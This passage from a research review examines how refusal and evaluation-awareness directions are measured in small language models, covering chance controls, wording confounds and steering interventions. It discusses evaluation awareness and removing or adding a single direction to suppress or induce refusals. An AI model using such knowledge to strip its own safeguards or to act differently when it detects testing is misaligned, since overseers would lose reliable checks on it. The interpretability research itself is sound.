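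With so few dimensions, a test of whether a direction lies in a given subspace can fail to distinguish related directions from random ones. As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson built three directions for moral content from three datasets. Because all three concern morality, each should project strongly onto the span of the other two. At content tokens in OLMo-3, the projections were 0.52 to 0.64 of the direction's length, well above the 95th percentile of 0.26 for covariance-matched random directions. At the template token, they were 0.40 to 0.47, below the random directions' 95th percentile of 0.557. A typical random direction should project about √(3/14.7) = 0.45 onto a three-dimensional subspace there, so the moral directions looked like random ones. A low projection for a refusal direction at that token would therefore not show whether refusal involves moral content.

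GPT-OSS-20B is a partial exception. Its participation ratio is just as low, but its moral directions projected at 0.53, slightly above the 95th percentile of 0.48. A low ratio is therefore a reason to run a positive control, but it doesn't determine the result.

Having few effective dimensions lowers the noise floor for a plain separation score. By the noise formula √(2·PR/n), with 100 prompts per class, the in-sample floor would be a d-prime of 0.4 to 0.5 at the template token, compared with 0.9 to 1.4 at the last content token. Angles are harder to interpret, because unrelated directions tend to have larger cosines when there are few effective dimensions. The cosine of 0.29 between Llorente-Saguer's two directions is large compared with what isotropic random directions would give. But if the small models' last template token has as few effective dimensions as the models in the table, 0.29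 is close to what two unrelated directions would give.

### Split-half agreement

Split-half agreement tests the direction itself, without a separation score. The researcher randomly splits each class's fitting prompts into two halves, computes a direction from each half, and averages the cosine between the two directions over many such splits. Under the null hypothesis that the direction is only estimation error, the cosines average zero, with a typical size of 1/√PR.

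In the idealised case used earlier, with 2,048 equally variable dimensions and a true d-prime of 2, the expected cosine between halves with m prompts per class is

4 / (4 + 2D/m)

With 100 prompts per class, each half has 50, and the cosine between the directions fitted to the two halves is 0.047. It rises to 0.33 with 1,000 prompts per class and 0.83 with 10,000. Halving the data makes each direction noisier than the one the researcher will use. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2c/(1 + c), corrects for this. For c = 0.047 it gives 0.089, the expected cosine between two directions that each use 100 prompts per class. The square root of that, 0.30, estimates the cosine between the fitted direction and the true one, and a researcher can calculate it without knowing the true direction. It matches the value derived earlier.

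Refusal directions in larger models agree closely when computed from separate halves of the prompts. Reblitz-Richardson split 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts in half 200 times and reported a corrected agreement of 0.99 for OLMo-3. High agreement shows that more prompts of the same kind would not change the direction. It doesn't show what the direction represents, because a difference in topic or length between the harmful and harmless prompts repeats in both halves as reliably as harm does. In Noël's experiments, two halves of one prompt set agreed at 0.9995, but directions for the same concept from differently worded sets had a cosine of only 0.37.

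The number of prompts needed also depends on how the researcher builds the contrast. Noël put the same task text in two framings, so that everything except the framing cancelled, and the direction from a single task had a cosine of 0.99 with the direction from the full set. In another researcher's contrast sets, the surface form varied from item to item. There, the direction from a single item had a cosine of only 0.14 with the full-set direction, although the directions from two halves of the set had a cosine of 0.93 with each other.

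### What choosing the best layer costs

Even a fixed direction with no information will score above or below 0.5 on a finite test set. If the two classes have identical distributions, the standard deviation of AUROC with n₁ and n₀ test prompts is

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12·n₁·n₀))

With 50 prompts per class, this is √(101/30,000), or about 0.058. A researcher who tests one layer and fixes the sign in advance will get an AUROC of 0.5 on average by chance. Taking the best of several layers, and counting an AUROC of 0.4 as 0.6 because the direction could be reversed, raises that average. The table gives the average result for layers whose chance errors are independent.

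| Independent layers searched | Average best AUROC from noise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.61 |
| 24 | 0.63 |

Chance can mislead a single study more than the averages suggest. An AUROC of at least 0.66 or at most 0.34 would occur by chance about 0.6 per cent of the time at one layer chosen beforehand, but nearly 6 per cent of the time as the best of ten. The control therefore has to repeat the choice of layer for each shuffle. If the researcher picks the best layer with the true labels and then shuffles the labels at that layer only, the null distribution doesn't account for the reported score being the best of ten.

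Neighbouring layers are not independent attempts, because the residual stream usually carries a chance difference between the test prompts from one layer to the next. If ten layers fall into three groups with nearly identical scores inside each group, the search amounts to three attempts and the average drops from 0.61 to 0.58. If all ten scores are the same, the search amounts to one attempt. Noël estimates that the layers counted as between 4 and 44.5 independent layers in a set of 15 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

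Using the same label shuffle at every layer automatically accounts for the search over layers, because the shuffled directions are then correlated across layers much as the real ones are. Drawing random directions separately for each layer would give too many independent attempts and set the chance floor too high. Noël tried to fix this by giving each random direction a correlation of 0.89 with the one before it, to match the real directions. But the correlation then fell to 0.31 over ten layers, faster than in the real directions, so the floor was still too high. Noël's evaluation-awareness directions fell below this floor in six of seven models, and below the shuffled-label floor in three. Noël therefore treats shuffled labels as the main control.

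Choosing the layer on separate prompts, as both Llorente-Saguer and Ermellino et al. did, removes the bias from the final score but doesn't make the chosen layer meaningful. When Noël resampled the test items for evaluation awareness, the best layer moved across 26 per cent of the layers at the median (about six layers in a 24-layer model) and 83 per cent in the worst case. The number of different layers that came out best ranged from 1 to 11. The curves were nearly flat at the top, so small changes in the sample were enough to move the maximum. Noël measured this only for evaluation awareness, but the best layer should be similarly unstable in Llorente-Saguer's survey of harmful and harmless requests, where the curves are also flat. A claim that refusal peaks at layer 12 therefore needs to be supported by the distribution of best layers under resampling.

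### Measured floors for evaluation awareness and refusal

Noël's study is the most thorough test of these floors in small models. It uses ten instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and SmolLM2 families. It mainly examines evaluation awareness, or whether a model represents that someone is testing it. Researchers build this direction the same way as a refusal direction, but from prompts that announce a test and prompts that suggest ordinary use. The usual score is the largest distance between AUROC and 0.5 at any layer, so it ranges from 0 to 0.5 and includes the choice of both layer and sign.

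Noël compared another researcher's published scores for four Qwen2.5 models with the floor from 200 random sign flips. The released code contained two prompt formats and no record of which one had produced the published scores, so Noël computed the floor for both. Across the eight combinations of model and format, directions without any content reached 70 to 116 per cent of the published scores, exceeding them in two cases.

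How far Qwen2.5-0.5B scored above chance depended on the format. Its published score of 0.211 was 2.1 standard deviations above the floor of 0.148 in one format, but only 0.2 standard deviations above the floor of 0.206 in the other. Of the four models, one exceeded its floor by two standard deviations only in the first format, and two others did so only in the second. Qwen2.5-7B's score of 0.190 was below the floor in both formats.

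Sampling error and the search over layers explain only part of these floors. If the 400 test items divide evenly between the two classes, the standard deviation of AUROC is about 0.03, and the best of 24 independent layers would average about 0.065 above 0.5. The floors for these two models were 0.148 to 0.220. Most of the remainder must come from the test sets, which differ so much that many arbitrary directions can partly separate them. In a separate set of 15 models, Noël could correct only for the search over layers. For the median model, that floor was 30 per cent of the reported score. The correlation between score and model size fell only from 0.60 to 0.56, so the original finding held under this weaker check.

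Noël then extended the test to refusal, using the harmful and harmless instructions of Arditi and colleagues. Only 3 of 11 combinations of model and concept exceeded their floor by at least two standard deviations. The results ranged from 0.9 standard deviations below the floor to 2.9 above it, with a median of 1.8 above.

The refusal directions had AUROCs close to 1, and Noël warns that this ceiling compresses the margin, so this result does not show that most of them are empty. As an invented example, suppose that shuffled directions average 0.35 on this scale with a standard deviation of 0.08. A perfect direction scores 0.5, only 1.9 standard deviations higher, so no direction could pass. The high floor set by the shuffled labels also means that harmful and harmless benchmark prompts are easy to separate along many directions. A better test of the refusal direction would use d-prime, which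 has no upper limit, or would count how many of the 200 shuffles score as high as the real labels.

### A leak that two controls missed

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe on ordinary prompts in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, then applied it to encoded text to test whether the models still represented the content. The probe passed a permutation test for 14 of 15 encodings. The researchers then set a stricter threshold using encodings that the models demonstrably could not read, where any score had to come from something other than the content. Only two encodings scored more than two standard deviations above the average of those scores.

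The stricter floor works because unreadable text removes only the meaning and keeps other differences between the classes, such as length, whereas shuffled labels remove those too. But this floor didn't catch a separate error that forced Zhang and colleagues to withdraw a result.

That experiment computed a harm direction from plain prompts and scored it on encoded versions of the same prompts. The direction separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly in all four models. When some prompts were held out of the fit and only their encoded versions were scored, AUROC fell to between 0.618 and 0.811, below each model's AUROC on held-out plain text. If a model can read an encoding, a prompt's encoded activation lies close to its plain one, so the near-perfect separation came partly from matching individual prompts already used in the fit. At equal training size, this matching raised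 AUROC by 0.19 to 0.38.

The floor that Zhang and colleagues measured on unreadable encodings missed the leak. A model would not be expected to represent a text it cannot read close to the original, so there was little leakage in the data used to measure the floor and a lot in the data it was applied to. Their permutation test also missed the leak, but rerunning the whole pipeline in the manner of Hewitt and Liang should have found it. If the researcher shuffles the labels of the plain prompts, refits the probe, and gives each encoded version the same shuffled label as its original, a probe that recognises individual prompts will still score well above 0.5. The simplest protection is to split the data by underlying prompt, so that all versions of a prompt, including paraphrases, translations and different templates, fall on the same side.

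## Wording controls: when the separation is real but is not refusal

A probe can beat every chance control and still detect something other than refusal. Shuffling the labels can rule out overfitting, but not a real difference between the two sets of prompts in length, punctuation, subject matter or source. If the harmful prompts are longer, for example, a probe that detects only length will still beat these controls, even on held-out prompts.

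### Punctuation, length and vocabulary

Llorente-Saguer found that final punctuation alone separated AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC above 0.99. For a yes-or-no feature like this one, the AUROC is ½(1 + p₁ − p₀), where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of prompts with the feature in the two sets. Llorente-Saguer reports shares of 100 and 0.1 per cent, which give an AUROC of 0.9995.

A probe can very easily detect the full stop if the researcher takes the activation at the last token of plain text. That token is a full stop in one set and nearly always a word in the other. The two have different embeddings, so the classes are separable even before the first layer. A chat template gives every prompt the same last token, but attention can still carry information about the full stop to that position. Llorente-Saguer removed all final punctuation before extracting activations, so the full stop doesn't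 explain the scores in that survey.

Other differences in wording remain after punctuation is removed. For the harmful and harmless instructions of Arditi and colleagues, Noël reports an AUROC of 0.993 from a bag-of-words classifier, which uses how often each word occurs in a prompt but not word order or activations. Length alone gives 0.799, or a d-prime of about 1.2 by the equal-variance formula. With 100 test prompts per class, that AUROC is about seven standard deviations above chance, so a probe that measured only length would easily pass a permutation test.

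A high bag-of-words score isn't always a sign of bad data, because some words, such as "ransomware", are good evidence that a request is harmful. It helps to look at which words the classifier relies on. In Noël's test set for evaluation awareness, where a bag of words also reached 0.993, the most useful words included "choice" and "would" for one class and "write" and "message" for the other. One class consists of multiple-choice questions and the other of real user requests, so these words reflect the format and have little to do with whether a model thinks someone is testing it.

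Researchers can run a similar check inside the model. Before the first layer, each position holds a fixed vector for its token, so the average over positions depends only on how often each token occurs. In models that also add a vector for each position, the average depends on length as well. A linear probe on this average is a form of bag-of-words classifier. If a probe on averaged activations performs nearly as well here as at its best layer, the later layers have added little information useful to the probe.

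### How much the direction depends on the choice of prompts

Evaluation awareness is convenient for measuring the effect of wording because a researcher can change how a prompt announces a test without changing the task. Noël wrote six texts that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs, or wrappers, around exactly the same task text. Across ten models, changing the tasks had almost no effect on the direction, while changing the wrapper turned it by about 68 degrees on average (the cosines of 0.9995 and 0.37 mentioned earlier).

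About 27 per cent of the variance in these directions was common to all wrappers, 40 per cent was specific to the text announcing the evaluation, and 32 per cent was specific to the text describing ordinary use. The average cosine of 0.37 includes pairs of wrappers that share one text. The percentages imply a cosine of only about 0.27 for two wrappers that share no text.

The scores and the ranking of the models also depend on the wrapper. In the four Qwen2.5 models, differences between models accounted for 0.8 per cent of the variance in the score. With a wrapper that contrasts a monitored trial with an agent working on a live task, Qwen2.5-0.5B scores 0.170 and Qwen2.5-7B scores 0.217. With one that contrasts the same monitored trial with a private everyday chat, the scores are 0.242 and 0.188. Evaluation awareness therefore appears to grow with model size under the first wrapper and shrink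 under the second.

Testing on more prompts hardly helps. Noël computes a reliability coefficient, the share of the variance affecting model rankings that comes from real differences between the models. With a single wrapper, it was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it to only 0.021, while unlimited wrappers would raise it to 0.54. These estimates come from four models in one family. When Noël repeated the experiment on two more families, the coefficient ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three, so its exact value is uncertain, but it was low in each.

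Noël compared the refusal results only with chance floors and did not repeat the wrapper experiment for refusal. The underlying problem still applies, because the difference-in-means method doesn't specify which harmful prompts to use, but the size of the effect may differ. Researchers can announce a test without changing the task, but they can't use a wrapper to make the same request harmful in one condition and harmless in the other, because the harm is in the request itself. The closest equivalent would be to pair each of several harmful prompt collections with each of several harmless ones.

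*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this kind for a larger model, Gemma 2 9B. The paper reports directions for 11 categories of request. Directions computed from different samples of the same category usually had cosines of 0.97 or more. But the direction from the harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, had a cosine of only 0.66 with the direction from the harmful prompts in CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply carry out. Both directions used harmless prompts from WildGuardMix, which should have made them more alike.

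The direction from CoCoNot's harmful prompts had a cosine of 0.72 with the direction from CoCoNot's "indeterminate" requests, which have no definite answer. That was slightly higher than its cosine with the direction from WildGuardMix's harmful prompts. This may be because every CoCoNot direction includes the difference in style between CoCoNot and WildGuardMix. Joad and colleagues argue against a dataset effect because their clustering puts CoCoNot's harmful prompts with the other safety categories. The closest of these categories come from SorryBench, another safety benchmark, with cosines of 0.81 to 0.89. But the SorryBench directions were also computed against harmless prompts from WildGuardMix, so a source effect could contribute to that similarity too.

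### Counting only what the probe adds to the text

A researcher can control for wording by training a text-only baseline and counting only the probe's improvement over it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* does this for the refusals of factual questions described earlier, which concern missing knowledge rather than safety. Its first baseline uses weighted word frequencies, and its second uses numerical features of the text. The third adds the question's domain, such as science or cinema, and the fourth also adds its expected difficulty. The gain is the probe's accuracy at its best layer minus the strongest baseline's accuracy on the same data splits.

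The gain in telling refusals from wrong answers was 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B. Qwen's gain was about four times the standard deviation between splits, while Llama's was within the variation between splits. All of Qwen's refusals were on questions about events after its training data ends. Among those questions alone, its gain rose to 9.6 points, so the probe wasn't just detecting recent dates.

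Ranking probes by their gain over the text alone can reverse the order given by raw accuracy. In Qwen, the probe for whether a question concerned recent events was 98.2 per cent accurate, but the text alone gave 95.2 per cent, a gain of 3 points. A reader who saw only the accuracies would take this probe for the study's best evidence of an internal representation.

In Qwen, the probe's score is the best from 29 layers, while the baseline's is the best from only four classifiers, so the expected gain is slightly above zero even with no signal. Llama's gain of 2.2 points doesn't show that it lacks a refusal signal. Llama refused 475 of the 487 recent-event questions that it failed to answer correctly, so a classifier could do well from the date alone, leaving the probe little to add. On two other collections of factual questions, a refusal probe on the same model beat the text baseline by 18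 to 25 points.

For a given model, the activation at the end of a prompt depends only on the prompt, so a sufficiently powerful text classifier could match any probe there. If a probe outperforms a classifier based on word counts, the model has computed something that word counts don't provide. Outperforming a large language model given the same text would be much harder, and a probe on a small model could fail to do so even if the small model represents harm well.

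For the same reason, a tie between a probe and a text classifier doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept. On Arditi and colleagues' prompts, the bag of words reaches an AUROC of 0.993, so no probe can improve on it by more than 0.007. Probes could score close to 1 both on a model that represented harm in detail and on one that only kept track of words. Noël adds that the comparison can be unfair to the probe. In the evaluation-awareness experiments, the text classifier learned from labelled examples of the test set, while the direction came from different prompts, without those labels. Noël therefore treats the high text score as evidence about the prompts, not the models. The remedy is to find prompts that a classifier can't separate by word counts alone.

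### Four groups of prompts instead of two

If harmfulness and refusal always occur together, even a large gain over a text-only baseline cannot show which one a probe detects. Joad and colleagues therefore cross the two in a two-by-two design. The table shows how an ideal harmfulness detector and an ideal refusal detector would score each group.

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Harm detector high, refusal detector high | Harm detector high, refusal detector low |
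| Benign request | Harm detector low, refusal detector high | Harm detector low, refusal detector low |

The usual comparison is between refused harmful requests and answered benign ones, which a harm detector and a refusal detector would separate in the same way. To tell which one a probe is, we can fit it on those two groups and score it on answered harmful requests and refused benign ones. With answered harmful requests as the positive class, the AUROC will be near 1 for a harm detector and near 0 for a refusal detector.

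Suppose that harmful content shifts the average activation by a vector h, and that refusing shifts it by f. The usual difference in means, between refused harmful requests and answered benign ones, is then h + f. Comparing refused with answered requests only within the harmful set, or only within the benign set, gives f. If h and f are at right angles and h is three times as long, the usual direction has a cosine of 0.95 with h and only 0.32 with f, so what researchers call a refusal direction would mostly represent harm.

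In Joad and colleagues' data, the usual direction is very stable across small samples. The evidence comes from 11,872 refused harmful prompts and 8,048 answered benign ones. In 100 resamples, the cosine with the full direction averaged 0.96 and never fell below 0.90, although a table in the same paper gives an average of 0.92. But the usual direction has a cosine of only about 0.10 with the direction computed from refused and answered *benign* prompts, which would fit a usual direction made up mostly of h.

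But the simple sum of h and f doesn't fit their data. It predicts that refusal should have the same direction among harmful requests as among benign ones, but the cosine between those two directions averaged 0.28. Sampling error explains little of the difference, because repeated estimates of the same direction agreed at 0.86 for harmful requests and 0.77 for benign ones. The model may represent the two kinds of refusal differently, or the refused and answered prompts may differ in other ways, since the model's behaviour determines which group each prompt falls into. The harmful requests it answers may be milder or vaguer, and the benign ones it refuses may contain alarming words. The two-by-two design separates harm from refusal, but the researcher still has to check the wording within each row.

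The direction for benign refusals also depends heavily on the dataset used to compute it. When Joad and colleagues computed it from 23 refused prompts in XSTest, it had a cosine of only 0.15 with the one from their main data. For the usual direction, the cosine between the XSTest and main-data versions was 0.70. The benign-refusal direction from the main data had a cosine of 0.39 with the usual direction from XSTest, but only 0.10 with the usual direction from the main data. That low cosine within the main data is good evidence that the usual direction isn't a general refusal direction, but much weaker evidence that benign refusals have a stable direction of their own.

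A well-trained model rarely answers harmful requests or refuses benign ones, so small groups are a practical obstacle. With 32 prompts in each of two groups, the standard deviation of AUROC under chance is 0.07. Labelling errors also matter more when a group is small. Joad and colleagues compared two automatic methods with human judgements on XSTest responses where their annotators agreed. Searching for stock phrases matched the human label in 90 per cent of cases, and a trained classifier did so in 96 per cent. If a model refuses 20 of 1,000 benign requests and the labelling method wrongly marks 2 per cent of the other responses as refusals, about half of the "refused" group will be requests that the model answered.

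### Does the direction track typical instructions?

One claim in online forum discussion is that the refusal direction tracks how much a prompt sounds like a typical instruction, not how dangerous it is. The argument is that rewording a command as a statement on the same subject moves the prompt much further along the direction than replacing a dangerous subject with a safe one.

A large effect of wording can explain the usual separation only if wording differs between the classes. Suppose that changing a command into a statement shifts the projection by 8, changing harmful content into harmless content shifts it by 1, and prompts of the same kind have a standard deviation of 0.3. If every prompt in the dataset is a command, the d-prime of 3.3 comes only from harm. The method used to build the direction also matters. Contrasting phrases that refuse with phrases that agree compares two styles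 of reply, so the resulting direction may well track style and need not be the same as one built from harmful and harmless requests.

If harmful prompts are mostly commands and harmless ones include many questions, a probe could separate the classes by sentence form. To test this, researchers can include commands, questions and statements in both classes and compute the AUROC within each form. A probe that only tracks typical instruction wording should then lose most of its advantage over chance.

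### Matched pairs and held-out sources

Matched pairs control for many features of wording. Each harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart with the same structure, such as "Write an email that tricks a customer into sharing a password" and "Write an email that reminds a customer to change a password". Averaging the differences within pairs largely cancels length, punctuation and grammatical form, and effects specific to one pair's words fade as the number of pairs grows. But anything the substitutions have in common remains, which could include rarer or more emotional vocabulary as well as harm. Testing the direction on harmless prompts with alarming words, as in XSTest, helps to separate the effects of vocabulary from those of harm.

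Rewriting a request can also change how the model interprets it. In an example from Joad and colleagues, a model refused on safety grounds to answer a question about destroying evidence at a crime scene, but asked for clarification when the question left out the explicit crime terms. Researchers therefore need to check the model's response to every rewritten prompt rather than assume the old label still applies.

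Topic is harder to control than sentence structure. Joad and colleagues sorted the prompts that should be refused into 18 subject areas and found that politics and law appeared in all 11 of their categories. They conclude that subject matter alone cannot explain the differences between the directions. But a difference in means depends on how common each subject is, and two categories can cover the same subjects in very different proportions. They also did not label the harmless prompts by subject, so the check does not show how much of each direction reflects topic differences between the prompts to refuse and the prompts to answer.

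A second experiment tests the role of topic more directly. Joad and colleagues rewrote the 32 prompts behind a direction so that each kept its subject but invited a different kind of refusal. They then recomputed the direction and tested how adding it changed the reasons Gemma gave for refusing. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, refusals citing its abilities rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two other rewrites of safety prompts had no such effect, and three rewrites of other prompts into safety prompts raised safety-based refusals only from 26 to between 30 and 33. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing, but only one of the six rewrites had a large effect.

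Testing on held-out sources shows whether a direction depends on the peculiarities of one dataset. Llorente-Saguer's survey held out HarmBench, JailbreakBench and XSTest from the fitting. The table gives the average AUROC over 12 models, including base models and models with refusal removed.

| Source of harmful prompts | Against Alpaca | Against XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.992 | 0.998 |
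| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

With Alpaca as the harmless set, replacing AdvBench with HarmBench raises the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 0.8 to 3.9 per cent. Some of the original separation was therefore specific to AdvBench, but most of it remains with HarmBench.

XSTest prompts are meant to sound harmful, so they should be harder to separate than everyday instructions. Surprisingly, they were easier to separate in all three rows. This may be because XSTest is mostly questions, while harm benchmarks are mostly commands. Testing on held-out sources can expose a feature peculiar to one dataset, but not one that all the harm benchmarks share. Fitting on matched pairs from one source and testing on matched pairs from another would control for both kinds of feature.

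## Causal tests: does the model use the direction?

A direction can separate harmful from harmless prompts, pass every control for chance and wording, and still have no effect on what the model writes. In the toy data from the first section, a probe along (0, 1) classified every prompt correctly. Suppose the later layers compute refusal from the first coordinate alone. Moving an activation along (0, 1) would then change the probe's output but not the model's response, whereas moving it along the less accurate difference-in-means direction, (0.6, 0.8), would change both.

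### Readable but unused

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that later layers may never use a property that a probe decodes. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked at cases where a model chose the wrong answer from about 50 candidates. A linear probe on the last layer still recovered the right answer in 74 per cent of them.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the features a truth probe relies on with those that affect the model's answers. They used the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which is well above the small range. They split its activations into sparse-autoencoder features, then ranked the features once by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction and once by how strongly the model's true-or-false answer responded to them. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared on both lists. Removing 16 shared features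 flipped the model's answer on 13 per cent of statements, compared with 6 per cent for 16 features found only on the probe's list and 1 per cent for 16 random features. When the team chose the features using half the statements and tested them on the other half, the first two figures were closer, at 12 and 8.5 per cent. The features found only on the probe's list therefore did affect the model's answers, but less than the shared features did.

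*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found a similar result for refusals in Qwen3-1.7B. It fitted one probe to the last-layer activations before the model's final normalisation and another to the same activations after it. The probes distinguished refusals from wrong answers with almost the same accuracy (88.9 and 89.4 per cent). But pushing activations along the first probe's direction made 41 per cent of held-out responses open like a refusal, compared with 92 per cent for an equal push along the second's.

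Separation is related to causal effect, as the earlier comparison of 36 datasets showed. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* also found that steering was more reliable where the differences between individual pairs of activations pointed the same way. A good separation score makes a causal role more likely, but it doesn't replace a causal test.

### What an intervention adds

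In an intervention, the researcher changes the activation along a direction while the model runs, then compares the responses with those of the unchanged model. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that combining reading a direction with steering along it is a stronger test than either alone.

For small changes, the effect is easy to write down. Let R be a refusal score, such as the log-odds that the response opens with a refusal. Let g be its gradient, the vector of rates at which R rises with each coordinate of the activation. Adding α times a unit vector v changes R by

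ΔR ≈ α(g·v)

and removing v from an activation x changes R by about −(v·x)(g·v). Adding a direction therefore tests whether the later layers respond to it. Removing it has an effect only if the activation also has a sizeable component along it, so removal is the closer test of what the model does with its own activations.

Large changes to a model's activations can disrupt it whatever their direction. *Does a single direction mediate refusal?* (Leung, 2026) cites a finding by Korznikov and colleagues that even a random vector shifts behaviour if it is large enough. When *Angular Steering* replaced its fitted directions with random ones, Qwen2.5-3B still behaved erratically. The usual control is to repeat the experiment with a random vector of the same size.

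For addition, "the same size" means a vector of the same length. For removal, only the vector's direction matters. In a stream of 1,536 dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically less than 3 per cent of the activation's length, so removing it changes almost nothing. The component along a fitted direction may be far larger. A covariance-matched random direction, as in the chance controls, would make a fairer comparison.

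Researchers also have to check abilities unrelated to refusal, because a model that has stopped writing coherent text doesn't refuse either. Detecting refusals by searching for stock phrases can hide this problem. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compared a keyword scorer with an independent judge on 160 responses, produced at steering strengths from zero upwards. The scorer caught only 46 of the 80 refusals the judge identified, with one false alarm. Under the strongest steering, the two agreed on half the responses, because the model often repeated itself. A fall in keyword refusals can mean the model complied, refused in different wording, or stopped writing coherently.

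### One direction is enough, but which one?

The claim that chat models use a refusal direction comes from Arditi and colleagues, who could reduce or induce refusals in all 13 of their models by removing or adding a single direction. Later work has mostly still found that one direction is enough, but that it can be any of several. Joad and colleagues found that their directions for 11 categories of request typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, yet steering along any of them gave a similar trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and wrongly refusing harmless ones. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang and Miehling, 2026) defines steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions needed to control a behaviour reliably. It reports a steering dimensionality of one for safety refusals, with several distinct directions giving comparable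 control.

The choice of direction affects how the model refuses. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) computed one direction from refusals for lack of knowledge and another from safety refusals. Adding either direction generally raised the refusal rate, though the size of the increase varied a lot between model families. In a matched pair of prompts, adding the knowledge direction led to a refusal that cited lack of knowledge, while adding the safety direction led to one that cited safety.

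Adding a direction can change the wording of a refusal without preventing it, so counting refusals can miss the effect. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) added a harmful-minus-normal direction while Gemma 2 9B was refusing prompts about itself. The model still refused, but its use of words related to content safety rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.1 to 2.2 under a random direction.

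### A task that sets harmfulness against refusal

A direction that makes a model refuse may do so by making the request seem harmful or by triggering refusal directly, so the refusal alone doesn't show whether it is a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which the two directions should have opposite effects. They used it on versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 that are larger than the small models covered here, so the result may not hold in small models.

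They began with the grouping of activations mentioned in the first section. At each layer, they averaged the activations of refused harmful requests and of answered harmless ones. For any other request, they took its activation's cosine with the first average and subtracted its cosine with the second, so that a positive result puts the request with the refused harmful ones. The informative cases are those where harm and refusal come apart:

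| | Last token of the request | Last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Groups with refused harmful requests | Groups with answered harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Groups with answered harmless requests | Groups with refused harmful requests |

In all three models, the pattern at the request's last token held on average across layers. At the template token, the pattern there appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2. Among the positions tested around the end of the prompt, only the request's last token sorted both mismatched groups by harm in every model.

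Wording may explain part of the left-hand column. The refused harmless requests and some of the answered harmless ones used for the average came from XSTest. The answered and refused harmful requests also shared sources, so grouping by source would look much like grouping by harm. Grouping by source would not produce the right-hand column, where requests group with others from different sources, so the evidence that the template token reflects refusal is stronger.

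In Llama 3, adding Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction to harmless requests produced refusals in up to 94 per cent of cases, and the refusal direction did so in up to 100 per cent. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction was much less effective.

The decisive test adds a question after the request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and the model must answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request the answer should be "No", which is also a common word in refusals. A direction that promotes refusing should not change that answer, whereas one that makes the request seem harmful should change it to "Certainly".

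| Request | Change to the activations | Correct answer | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Towards harmful | No | Moves to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Towards refusal | No | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmless | Away from refusal | No | Tends to become affirmative |
| Harmful | Towards harmless | Certainly | Moves to "No" |
| Harmful | Away from refusal | Certainly | Does not move to "No" |

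These results are for Qwen2, but the other models and wordings of the question gave similar ones. The refusal direction seems to shift the answer between "no" and "yes" regardless of harm, which fits Zhao and colleagues' view that it mainly carries a surface signal.

The comparison isn't quite even, because they applied the two directions to different tokens. They applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the added question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they applied it to the whole input, including the template. Some of the contrast may therefore come from where they intervened. They also report no test of a random direction of matching size. Their test of harmful-minus-harmless directions computed at other token positions, all applied before the question, partly substitutes for that control. In Qwen2 and Llama 3, the direction from the request's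 last token changed the answer most.

Harmfulness may not have a single direction either. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other kinds of harm, while the corresponding refusal directions averaged 0.89. Moving hateful requests towards harmless along their own category's direction changed the model's verdict to "No" every time, as did moving them along the direction for adult content. Moving them along the direction for political campaigning did so in 32 per cent of cases.

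### Three directions that produce the same opening

The most detailed intervention in a small model concerns the refusals of factual questions described earlier, which may not share a direction with safety refusals. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found three refusal directions in Qwen3-1.7B. One came from the logistic probe, one was a single sparse-autoencoder feature, and an optimiser found the third by searching for the vector that most increased the probability of a refusal opening. The three directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart.

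The study pushed activations along each direction on 30 questions that the model normally answered wrongly. With a push about as long as the activation itself, the probe's direction made 97 per cent of responses open like a refusal, usually with "As". Only 30 per cent were full refusals, compared with 27 and 30 per cent for the other two directions. When asked who directed the film *Emilia Pérez*, for example, the model normally gave a wrong name. After the push, it began with "As of 2024" and then gave a different wrong name.

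Three random directions and a probe fitted to shuffled labels produced full refusals in at most 13 per cent of cases, so the effect is specific to the fitted directions. But the effect may be limited to changing the opening word. Forcing the response to begin with "As", with the activations unchanged, produced full refusals in 37 per cent of cases, and forcing "No" did so in 27 per cent. With only 30 questions, a rate of 30 per cent has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 15 to 49 per cent, so the sample is too small to distinguish these results or to show that they are equal.

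Pushing activations away from refusal turned most refusals into wrong answers, which suggests that the model hadn't known the answers it withheld. Most correct answers stayed correct. Pushing towards refusal did more damage, and only 57 per cent of correct answers stayed correct when the added vector was about as long as the activation.

### Why an effect does not identify a direction

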